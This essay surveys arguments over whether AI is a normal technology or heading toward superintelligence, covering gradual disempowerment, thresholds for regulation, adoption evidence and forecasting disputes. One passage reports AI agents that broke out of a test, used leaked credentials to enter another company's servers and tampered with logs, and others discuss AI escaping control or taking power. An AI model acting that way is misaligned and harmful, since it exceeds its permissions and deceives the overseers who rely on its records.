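In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published several years before ChatGPT, the technology writer Kevin Kelly drew on nature to argue against the idea of a superhuman AI. Biologists now draw evolution as a disc that spreads outward from the earliest life, with every living species on the rim, rather than as the ladder with humans at the top that many people picture. Bacteria and cockroaches are as evolved as people because their unbroken lines of successful ancestors are just as long. Kelly argues that there is no ladder of intelligence either. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are cleverer than people. He takes this to show that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a single scale of intelligence.

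Kelly compares a mind to an ecosystem, in which many kinds of thinking, such as deduction and spatial reasoning, depend on one another. He expects engineers to create new kinds, just as they gave aircraft fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping wings. The result would resemble the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago, rather than a nuclear explosion. AI would become more varied and more alien to us, but not necessarily "above" us.

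Kelly's image of evolution as a disc is more accurate than the image of a ladder, but it gives less reassurance about AI than he supposes. Humans are no more evolved than the many species they have driven to extinction. They had an advantage in a few respects that mattered, and an AI system might need no more than that. Language models have also weakened Kelly's claim that, because every design involves trade-offs, a general-purpose mind could never outperform specialised ones. A single model now translates, summarises and writes code, often better than the separate programs engineers used to build for each task.

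Kevin Kelly's point about experiments has held up better. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no system could work out how human cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the need for new data as one of the outside limits in their argument.

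Farrell and Shalizi mention the weather only in passing. They include statistical approximations of turbulent weather among their coarse-grainings, so they are comparing AI to a forecaster's model, not to the weather itself. An important difference is that a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, whereas a social media company that predicts which videos people will like and then shows them those videos may change what they like. Farrell and Shalizi quote the complexity scientist Simon DeDeo, who warned in 2017 that very little was known about such feedback, and they consider the question still open.

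Comparisons with nature give weaker support than comparisons with markets to the claim that people can stay in control of AI. People have always lived with storms and epidemics, mostly by sheltering from them and repairing the damage. If AI were like them, the best policy would be resilience, and that claim would be hard to defend.

### Whether companies are already superintelligent

Some people say that companies are already superintelligences. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sets out their reasoning in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*. A company can outperform any individual at many kinds of mental work, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as the good of humanity. People who hold the superintelligence view fear an AI system that fits this description. If societies have coped with companies, perhaps they can cope with such a system too.

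Companies, however, are superhuman only in some respects. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* distinguishes tasks that can be divided among many people from tasks that cannot. A large firm can design every part of a smartphone because thousands of engineers can work on different parts at once. On work that cannot be divided, a firm does no better than a very good individual, and sometimes worse. *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed largely alone. An AI system might do work that companies cannot, and a society's experience with companies would then be a poor guide to that system.

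Companies also consist of people. A reader called Seth argued that markets, bureaucracies and democracies would cease to exist if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would not. He was commenting on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log about the shoggoth essay. Another reader replied that the essay was written to reject that fear. That may well be its purpose, but a metaphor cannot show that the fear is groundless.

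The people inside an institution also restrain it in ordinary ways. Officials adapt orders that make no sense locally. If the Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, the Navy, which also flies planes, may alert its friends in Congress. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that chief executives would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. Farrell and Shalizi quote him to disagree, but his prediction shows why the people matter. A company that replaced its staff with such agents would still legally be a company, but it would lose much of what has made companies governable.

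The best reply is that today's AI systems do not pursue plans as a single agent either. *AI as social technology* cites research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that language models tend to become less coherent the longer they reason, and that making the models larger does not easily fix this. Rewording an instruction can also produce quite different answers. Farrell and Shalizi also expect staff to game AI systems, much as Chinese provincial officials distorted the economic statistics on which their promotion depended. An organisation full of AI agents might therefore have as much internal conflict as a government ministry and be as hard to steer.

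The comparison with a ministry describes current models reasonably well, and it should make people doubt forecasts of perfectly obedient digital workforces. It is less secure as a claim about later systems, because companies that sell AI agents have good reason to make them more coherent over long tasks. If they succeed, the resemblance will fade. Even if agents remain incoherent, that offers little protection, since a thousand agents with conflicting goals can do damage faster than a human manager can discover it.

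### Institutions that no longer need people

The comparison with markets and states can also support a much more pessimistic conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives could cause people to permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine. They consider this an existential risk.

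The argument starts from the fact that institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives people leverage. When nineteenth-century factory workers went on strike, the factory stopped, so its owner had to negotiate. If AI gradually took over the work, a firm might replace its accountants because its competitors had done so, and a government might come to collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead of from wages. Each decision might be sensible for whoever made it. The firms and the government would still function, but they would lose little by ignoring what most people want.

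If AI spreads slowly, people will have more time to correct mistakes, but this helps only if they still have the power to correct them. The record of markets may not be reassuring either. If markets have served people tolerably well because they depended on people, that record shows little about how they would behave once they no longer did.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this and a similar scenario and finds that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, since the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires many smaller advances that together make most human work dispensable, even though it doesn't require any one dramatic breakthrough. If progress stalled halfway, or if people kept moving to new tasks as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, workers would keep much of their leverage.

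Farrell and colleagues recount a history that supports a different reply. Print led to editors, peer review and libel law, and markets led to deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets. These institutions worked unevenly and needed constant revision, but they reduced the harm. Societies may well reduce the harm from AI in the same way. Farrell and colleagues stress, however, that such institutions resulted from long, deliberate efforts by people inside and outside the industries concerned. Those people could use their votes, labour and purchasing power to press their case. The precedent is therefore a reason to build the new institutions early, while people still have that leverage. It would be much less relevant to a society that had waited too long.

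### Objections to the vocabulary

Several critics think the whole discussion of coming superintelligence rests on misleading words. Sinha traces the problem to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics. His co-applicant Marvin Minsky later called intelligence a "suitcase word", because people pack so many unrelated mental processes into it. Sinha also objects to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations". The word implies that the system normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse, when it predicts plausible text in the same way whether the result is true or false.

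That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it shows less than Sinha claims. A barometer also works the same way whether it is right or wrong, and its readings are still informative about the weather. The word "hallucination" doesn't settle whether a language model contains anything like a representation of truth, which is a question for people who study the inside of models.

Sinha makes a similar complaint about phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports of AI agents that acted outside their instructions. But even in Sinha's plainer account of one such incident, the agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers and tampered with the logs. That description would alarm a security engineer even though it contains no metaphor about minds.

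A vague word like "AGI" can still do harm by making a drastic policy seem to have no downside. Shortly after Trump's election to a second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person answered that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

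The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) suspects that the alarming talk is self-interested. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, he contends that the American AI companies really fear competition, and that a frightening story may help them stop fighting one another and win protection from China. Alexander replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

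The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it does not show that the fear is correct. Companies can also exploit a danger they sincerely believe in. Doctorow could be right about their motives and Alexander right about the danger, so neither argument settles whether a superintelligence is coming.

Watters dislikes the word "normal" as much as Sinha dislikes "superintelligence". She sees the word as part of a story in which technology always moves in one direction, called progress, and people can only adjust. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and concluded that engineers serve the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting their work as neutral. She thinks calling a technology normal hides the fact that particular people chose it and that others could refuse it.

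Her reading is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor in taking them to mean that AI is mundane, which they have denied. They insist as firmly as she does that people can decide how to use AI, but they mostly discuss how quickly and safely it will spread, and hardly consider that a society might decide against it. A school board or a hospital can turn down a more capable system as easily as it can turn down today's chatbots, provided it does not yet depend on them.

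## The case that AI is normal now but might not stay so

The comparisons with markets and bureaucracies describe today's AI better than they describe what might follow it. Some commentators therefore treat AI as a normal technology for now but expect, or at least allow, that a more capable system would end this period. They then have to say which system that would be and how anyone would recognise it.

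### What the two teams agreed

In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop at which Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* team looked for short-term predictions they strongly disagreed on. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended, then brought the two teams together to write down the views they shared, and Asterisk published the result that November.

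The two teams agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. A system that writes excellent legal briefs but needs months of engineering before it can handle tax returns would not qualify, because strong AGI would pick up tax work the way a talented new colleague does.

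Both teams chose strong AGI as the dividing point because of what happens to people when AI takes over a task. Before strong AGI, those people can usually move to work that AI still does badly. The same is true of research, where automating one step leaves another as the bottleneck. But strong AGI would learn the new work sooner than the people it had displaced. Both teams therefore accept that AI will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

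This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim two months earlier that outside limits would apply even to AI that improved itself. If the limits lie in institutions such as hospitals and courts, a more capable system should face them too. They answer that strong AGI is a property of a system together with its surroundings, and that no company can produce it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. The system would have to learn from real clients and real mistakes, which would limit how fast it could develop, so they infer that strong AGI cannot arrive soon. If it arrived by 2035 anyway, they would conclude that their view had failed or was no longer useful.

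"AI as Normal Technology" concedes less than it first appears to, because saying what evidence would refute a view does not mean accepting that such evidence could occur. A geologist who says that rivers need a million years to cut a canyon can agree that a canyon cut in ten years would refute her, without agreeing that any river could do it.

Because the sentence specifies timing, the two teams can also endorse it for different reasons. If strong AGI develops slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might stay useful along the way, though they consider the end point too remote to foresee. The same system could therefore refute their view if it arrived in 2033 but not if it arrived in 2080. The *AI 2027* team care about what the system can do, and the date matters to them mainly because they expect it soon. In November 2025, their median estimates for its arrival ranged from 2030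 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

A late arrival probably would not make strong AGI a normal technology. It is called abnormal because it would learn every new task better than the people it displaced, and that reason would apply equally in 2080. A slow arrival would give schools and legislators time to adjust, but displaced workers would still have no task to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. But strong AGI could by definition do that work too, so people would keep it only if they insisted on doing so.

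In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The joint statement avoids this because it is conditional, and each team can assign its own probability to the condition. The warning does apply to someone who believes both that outside limits constrain every possible AI system and that those limits will stop holding at some level of capability, because the two beliefs contradict each other.

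### Romero, Thompson and Williams

In *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology*, Alberto Romero separates the AI tools anyone can use today, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from ideas that circulate in San Francisco, such as superintelligence and a future without work. Romero, who writes a newsletter from Europe, was responding to a viral post about the anxiety of people who build AI in San Francisco, and he tells his readers to discard those ideas for their own peace of mind. If the ideas are true, he argues, readers can do nothing about them. If they are false, readers who worry about them will have spent the early years of an ordinary technological revolution worrying about science fiction. If they are half true, learning to use the present tools is still the best preparation.

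This is decent advice for an individual who has a job and can only worry about so much. It is not evidence about AI, and Romero does not present it as evidence, since he recommends the stance "whether that's right or wrong". The advice fails for people who can do something about the second bowl, such as legislators and the staff of AI companies. Romero approves of asking which policies could manage a transition to AI, but that question seems hard to answer without some opinion on where the transition leads, which belongs to the bowl he discards.

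Thompson leaves open whether AI will stay normal, but he finds that the normal technology view fits much of the evidence so far. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and jobs and pay for radiologists were still rising. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and could not yet do any job from 2022 from end to end. Thompson also argues that bubbles, early chaos and arms races are not signs that a technology is abnormal. Railways produced a financial bubble, coal mines were chaotic before safety rules caught up, and locksmiths have always had an arms race with lockpickers.

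Thompson then asks what happens if the view is wrong, and he sees the danger in recursive self-improvement. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that self-improvement would arrive by 2028. Thompson notes that prediction markets gave the Democrats the same chance of winning the next presidential election. Clark's estimate is one man's judgement, and his company is among those trying to achieve self-improvement. But preparing for a Democratic president would not seem alarmist, and even a 30% chance of self-improvement would justify some preparation.

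In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams breaks the superintelligence view into three predictions: AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who accept that capabilities are improving fast but doubt the predicted speed and scale. One of their reasons is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and these predictions amount to claiming the fastest transformation in human history. But he thinks none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that the best of them do not dispute the direction.

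His distinction reveals a disagreement that the joint statement does not make explicit. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Williams said there would be "nothing normal about" a world with AI more capable than people, even if the AI did what people wanted. He thinks the level of capability AI eventually reaches would make it abnormal, and slow progress would only postpone that. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a change as large as the industrial revolution can still be normal if it follows the usual path over decades.

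The opening post of *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, sides with Williams. Its writer had read an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. The writer objected that an AI that could run Apple for Tim Cook would not be normal, however gradually it arrived. Someone replied that an executive might instead rely on many narrow systems, each good at one kind of decision. The forecast that executives will defer to AI could therefore describe either better versions of ordinary tools or an AI that can run a company.

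Williams supports his claim about direction with the forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven skill gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. Meanwhile, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years has held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but they add that its predictions about social effects were "overall not directionally correct", and that Kokotajlo conceded this. This is an awkward exception for Williams because calling AI "normal" is a claim about its effects on society, which someone can get wrong even when they predict the technology correctly.

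### What a line would do for policy

Distinguishing present AI systems from later ones would let governments regulate each according to what it can do. A school that buys a tutoring program needs to know whether it teaches well and protects pupils' data. Rules meant to stop an AI system from escaping human control would make the program more expensive without helping pupils. But if officials concluded that no AI system will ever need such rules, they would have none ready for a system that did. By making the distinction, they could leave tutoring programs under ordinary product law and write stricter rules in advance, to take effect once a developer built a system of a specified kind.

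Much of the policy that the two teams endorse in Asterisk is useful for both present tools and more capable future systems. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, auditors to test systems during training as well as after it, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agree that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They disagree about what will work later. The *AI 2027* team think that controls other than alignment can manage weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they are right, even a long record of well-controlled tools would be little evidence that the next system could be controlled.

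Drawing a line between present tools and more capable future systems can encourage people to put off preparing until the line is crossed. The AI Futures Project objects to the way Narayanan and Kapoor set some risks aside as "speculative", and to the idea that nobody should prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Suppose a government needs four years to set up a competent inspectorate, and clear signs of a dangerous system appear two years before the system does. If the government starts only when it sees the signs, the inspectorate will be ready two years after the system arrives. It can be sensible to apply strict rules only once the line is crossed, but governments have to start preparing them well before then.

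AI could also become dangerous while the economy still looked normal, since, as Mounk points out, slow adoption by companies does not rule out an existential risk. The average growth and low unemployment that Thompson begins with are therefore good evidence that AI is economically normal, but weak evidence that it is safe.

### Change without a moment

Neither team expects a sharp boundary. The *AI 2027* team thinks progress will be continuous, and in a footnote to the statement they say AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. They have in mind a long period in which AI matches the best people at most jobs but not yet all.

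Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that people treat four kinds of AI progress as a single boundary: self-improvement, humanlike thinking, the capacity to transform the economy, and superintelligence. He said one term could cover all four while they were far off, but the differences matter more as AI gets closer. He argues that none of the four implies any of the others, so AI might reach them decades apart.

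Gradual change can still have abrupt effects, and the point about research held up by its slowest step shows how. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work behind each research advance and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*).

Suppose that automated research tasks take no time and the rest take as long as before. Research then goes twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% adds far more speed than the first 50% did. This simple model helps explain how *AI 2027* can predict both continuous progress and a dramatic acceleration once AI does all of the research.

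The same formula shows where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. If a fifth of the time goes to work AI cannot speed up, such as collecting real-world data, research can never go more than five times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. A reader of the statement asked the *AI 2027* team about an intermediate case in which AI does 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while people supply the creative ideas. On these assumptions, research would go about 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast. Both teams could call that normal, but if the same trend continued for a few more years, it might lead to the future either team predicts.

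Present AI tools and more capable future systems could differ even if no sharp boundary separates them. Similarly, nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but countries still set a voting age. That works partly because age is easy to check, and partly because countries don't raise the limit each time a new group of teenagers reaches it.

### Moving the line

Sceptics about AI have a reputation for judging each model as if it were the last. Anyone who does this will go on finding AI normal indefinitely. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of judging, at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent. Alexander is not neutral, and Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics, but the mistake is tempting. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains of people who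 will not accept how much present AI can do, let alone that its capabilities will keep growing.

AI companies tend to set the threshold between present tools and more capable future systems closer to their own products. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a briefing on the company's new Astra model by welcoming his audience to the era of AGI. He conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold. The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a newsletter for business leaders, reports the remark and proposes four thresholds instead: reasoning, acting effectively in the world, having inner experience, and behaving socially and morally. Its author considers the first met and the second a long way off. Whether Brockman was right depends on which threshold he meant, so his claim is of little use to a legislator.

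People sometimes change their standards honestly, because they learn that a test measured less than they had thought. It helps to check whether they said so before a system passed. Narayanan and Kapoor did so with benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare AI models. In Asterisk, they agreed that AI might match or beat experts on all the prominent benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but said this would not mean AI could do the corresponding jobs.

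The two teams' shared prediction about science is more open to challenge. They agreed that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to "independently discover new science". Ten months after they published this, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports that a computer has checked the proof. The teams could reply that mathematics is not science, or that the model did not work independently because people chose the problem. Either reply might be fair, but it would come after the event, since the teams had not said how much human help would disqualify a discovery.

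### Which tests would give a warning

Four tests come up repeatedly in these arguments: whether AI can do all cognitive work, whether it can act alone, whether it can produce new knowledge and whether it can improve itself. To be useful for policy, a test should give people outside AI companies some warning before a system has its effects.

By that standard, doing all cognitive work is the worst of the four, although the joint statement relies on it. Nobody could confirm that a system had passed until it had tried nearly everything, and by then the effects would be obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily recognize AGI even after someone had built it. But researchers could test early for one ingredient of strong AGI, the ability to learn an unfamiliar job quickly. The reader who asked about automated research also asked whether an AI system might learn to handle complicated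 travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Researchers could try this on any new model, using newly invented tasks that no model had trained on. If the number of examples required fell steeply from one model to the next, that would be a warning of strong AGI and would especially surprise Narayanan and Kapoor.

Outsiders can more easily track AI's ability to act alone. Williams cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that the best systems complete with a 50% success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. That length has doubled every three to four months since 2024. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would grow from one day to about eleven days in a year.

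But a system that succeeds only half the time can't be left unsupervised. Narayanan points out that an agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed at the same seven tasks out of ten, so its owner could leave those seven to it, or it might fail unpredictably at any of the ten, so somebody would have to check them all. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two cases. The team measured reliability directly in models released over about two years and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply. He concludes that an agent can currently have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. A system that reliably combined all three would be a clear break with present tools, and testers could look for that combination in controlled trials before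 any hospital or bank relied on the system.

Narayanan has also committed to a milder test. According to *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test of its kind because it names a product and a date, but people could still disagree about what counts as "fairly general" and how many mistakes the assistant could make and still be said to have "worked".

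New knowledge produced by an AI system is the clearest signal of change, at least in mathematics, where others can check the proof. But it gives poor warning, because outsiders may hear of a discovery only when a company announces it, and there is no agreed way to measure how close a system is to the next one. In July 2026 Narayanan called creativity the prime example of a task that nobody can verify, because people do not understand their own creativity well enough to design clear tests for it. He thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that led to many great discoveries, though he offered his explanation as a set of hypotheses.

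AI self-improvement should give the earliest warning, because it would come before the systems that people fear. It would also test the two teams' predictions, since one expects it to lead to an explosion of capability and the other expects a shortage of real-world data, or a similar limit, to hold it back. In Asterisk they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want the public to learn quickly from the companies about capability trends and safety incidents. The people best placed to notice rapid improvement early work for those companies, which have commercial reasons to exaggerate some of their progress and conceal the rest. Independent researchers have begun to assess how much AI speeds up AI research, but they depend on the access that companies grant.

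Self-improvement is also a matter of degree, but a government could set a threshold for it, as countries do for adulthood. It could decide now that stricter rules will apply once people do less than, say, a tenth of the work that goes into a new model. The figure would be arbitrary, and hours of work would be a crude measure, because the remaining tenth might include all the important decisions. Inspectors would also have to count the hours themselves, since a company near the threshold would have an incentive to give its staff extra work to avoid the stricter rules.

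## The case that today's systems are already not normal

A government that sets a threshold for later AI systems assumes that today's systems fall below it, and some writers reject that assumption. They see present chatbots as the early stage of something without precedent, though they don't claim that these chatbots are superintelligent. They think it is a mistake to call a technology normal just because it has had little effect so far.

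Alexander made the fullest version of this case in his reply for the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him that September. In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests at several organisations, which gave both sides new evidence.

### A technology that helps to make its successor

Language models, unlike electric motors, can help design what comes after them. A model that writes code can write part of the program that adapts it to a law firm's files, and part of the code its developers use to train the next model. Developers also build each new model largely with the methods they used for the last one, so a tool and its more capable successor may differ only in degree.

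In *AI is not a normal technology*, the newsletter writer theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. theahura has heard no reason why any human task, including managing other AI systems, would be impossible for AI to learn, and suggests teaching it a task by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and adding the recordings to the next round of training. If AI becomes better than people at everything, theahura thinks it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left.

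The recipe suits tasks that people do often. A company could record thousands of hours of staff processing insurance claims, but not thousands of hospital mergers. Human managers also see few mergers and still learn from them, so this objection holds only while AI needs many more examples than people do. The conclusion about jobs isn't true by definition either. Chess programs have been better than every grandmaster for about twenty years, but people still pay to watch grandmasters play each other. Chess may be a poor model for a whole economy, but it shows that people will sometimes pay a person to do something AI can do.

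Like Thompson, others consider AI abnormal because even its developers do not foresee all its abilities. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, told Cybernews in *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that comparisons with earlier revolutions give a false sense of security, because people feel they already know how to cope with the next one.

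### The people who adopt fastest

Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence for slow adoption from cautious institutions, such as hospitals that buy software to predict sepsis. Alexander thinks the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens. A hospital that wanted such a tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion on a treatment plan only has to type a question.

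Alexander, a doctor, cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without any decision by a hospital or law firm. He attributes it to AI's generality, which lets people consult it roughly as they would a junior colleague, with little to reorganise first.

He also doubts that companies are as careful as the normal technology view requires. Shortly before he wrote, the social network X updated its AI system, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and people kept using it to check facts.

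Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption figures often count everyone who uses AI, whatever they use it for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They accept that AI feels faster than the internet did, and explain that people once waited years for cheap computers and good connections, but now everyone gets a new AI feature at once and has to decide whether to use it.

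The two surveys of doctors probably asked different questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about what doctors were doing in 2024. But Alexander's case does not depend on doctors. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and slow adoption in hospitals is not evidence about any of them. AI companies face little regulation and know their own tools better than anyone else. The American defence department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four of these companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

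Slow adoption would also be a poor guide to danger if harmful uses required less of an AI system than useful ones. *Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) relays this argument from Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch. A system that succeeds at hacking tasks half the time is already dangerous, but one that replaces a worker has to be right nearly every time, on a much wider range of tasks.

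Some simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

while the chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 50% and ten attempts, an attacker who needs one success gets it 99.9% of the time. An employer who needs ten correct pieces of work in a row gets them 0.1% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one attack may stop the next, so the true gap is smaller. Still, the same model could be a hopeless employee and a serious intruder.

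### Slow does not mean normal

One can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption and still reject the word "normal". How quickly hospitals and courts adopt a technology depends a good deal on the institutions themselves, so it is weak evidence about the technology. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, and few people would have noticed much change in their lifetimes, but it altered human life more than almost anything since. AI's early effects would be gradual if it were like electricity, but they might be just as gradual at the start of a much larger change.

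Alexander makes a similar point about the continuous speed-up he expects in AI research. He writes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

The long record of false alarms about new machines does not settle whether AI is normal either. Anyone who reasons only from that record will deny every unprecedented change, including real ones. Still, the record is a reason to want good evidence before believing in such a change, and the continuity argument does not provide it. The argument shows only that AI could be abnormal even if its effects are gradual. To show that AI is abnormal, its supporters have to rely on what AI can do, above all its ability to take over some of the thinking that goes into new technology.

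Part of this dispute is still about whether the word "normal" can cover a change as large as the industrial revolution. The opening post of *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* compares humanlike AI to a new form of life, of a kind humans have not dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. The writer believes such machines would be conscious and should have legal rights. Someone could reject both beliefs and still think machines able to do most human work would be unprecedented.

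### Acting before the evidence is in

The choice of word matters more when it affects how long governments wait. Alexander's main example is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that the world rarely changes quickly and that such extrapolations rest on unproven assumptions.

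Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters when they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. Catastrophic misalignment means an AI system doing enormous harm while pursuing aims nobody intended. By "speculative," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

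Alexander replies that people are also deeply uncertain about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. He objects most to the conclusion he thinks policymakers will draw, that if they are uncertain enough about a danger, they can act as if they were sure of being safe.

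The asteroid YR4 supports Alexander's case better than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Astronomers kept measuring it even though the true risk might have been zero, and they had seven years to act if the news was bad. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour research into misalignment, so the question is what else to do in the meantime.

That depends on how quickly the danger could grow. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 beds and 10 patients with a new disease, and the number of patients doubles every three days. After ten days about 100 beds are full, and the hospital still looks quiet to a visitor. Ten days later there are no beds left. The two sides dispute whether the danger from AI grows this way, and Alexander chose the example of Covid-19 with hindsight. He raises the objection about hindsight himself and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as an alarm that came to nothing.

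Precaution has its own drawbacks, which Narayanan and Kapoor described in May 2026. They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it responds to harm that has not happened, restricts people who would not be responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They accept that precaution can be justified but want stronger reasons for it than for ordinary rules.

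That demand is fair, and many preparations easily meet it. For example, a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents does not take any product off the market. Both sides support such rules, and Alexander considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The two sides still disagree about whether governments should ever stop a company from training or releasing a model before that model has harmed anyone.

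### What the rejoinder leaves unanswered

Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Alexander's response mostly "talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point. Their best example of his talking past them is his remark about evolution on the savanna. They reply that they meant trained people with tools, which answers the remark completely.

Alexander also argues from the history of forecasting rather than from biology. In 1980, he writes, professional pundits would have looked like the best forecasters possible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found ordinary people who did better, whom he called superforecasters, and later teams and methods of combining forecasts did better still. Anyone who had declared a limit at one of these stages would have been wrong.

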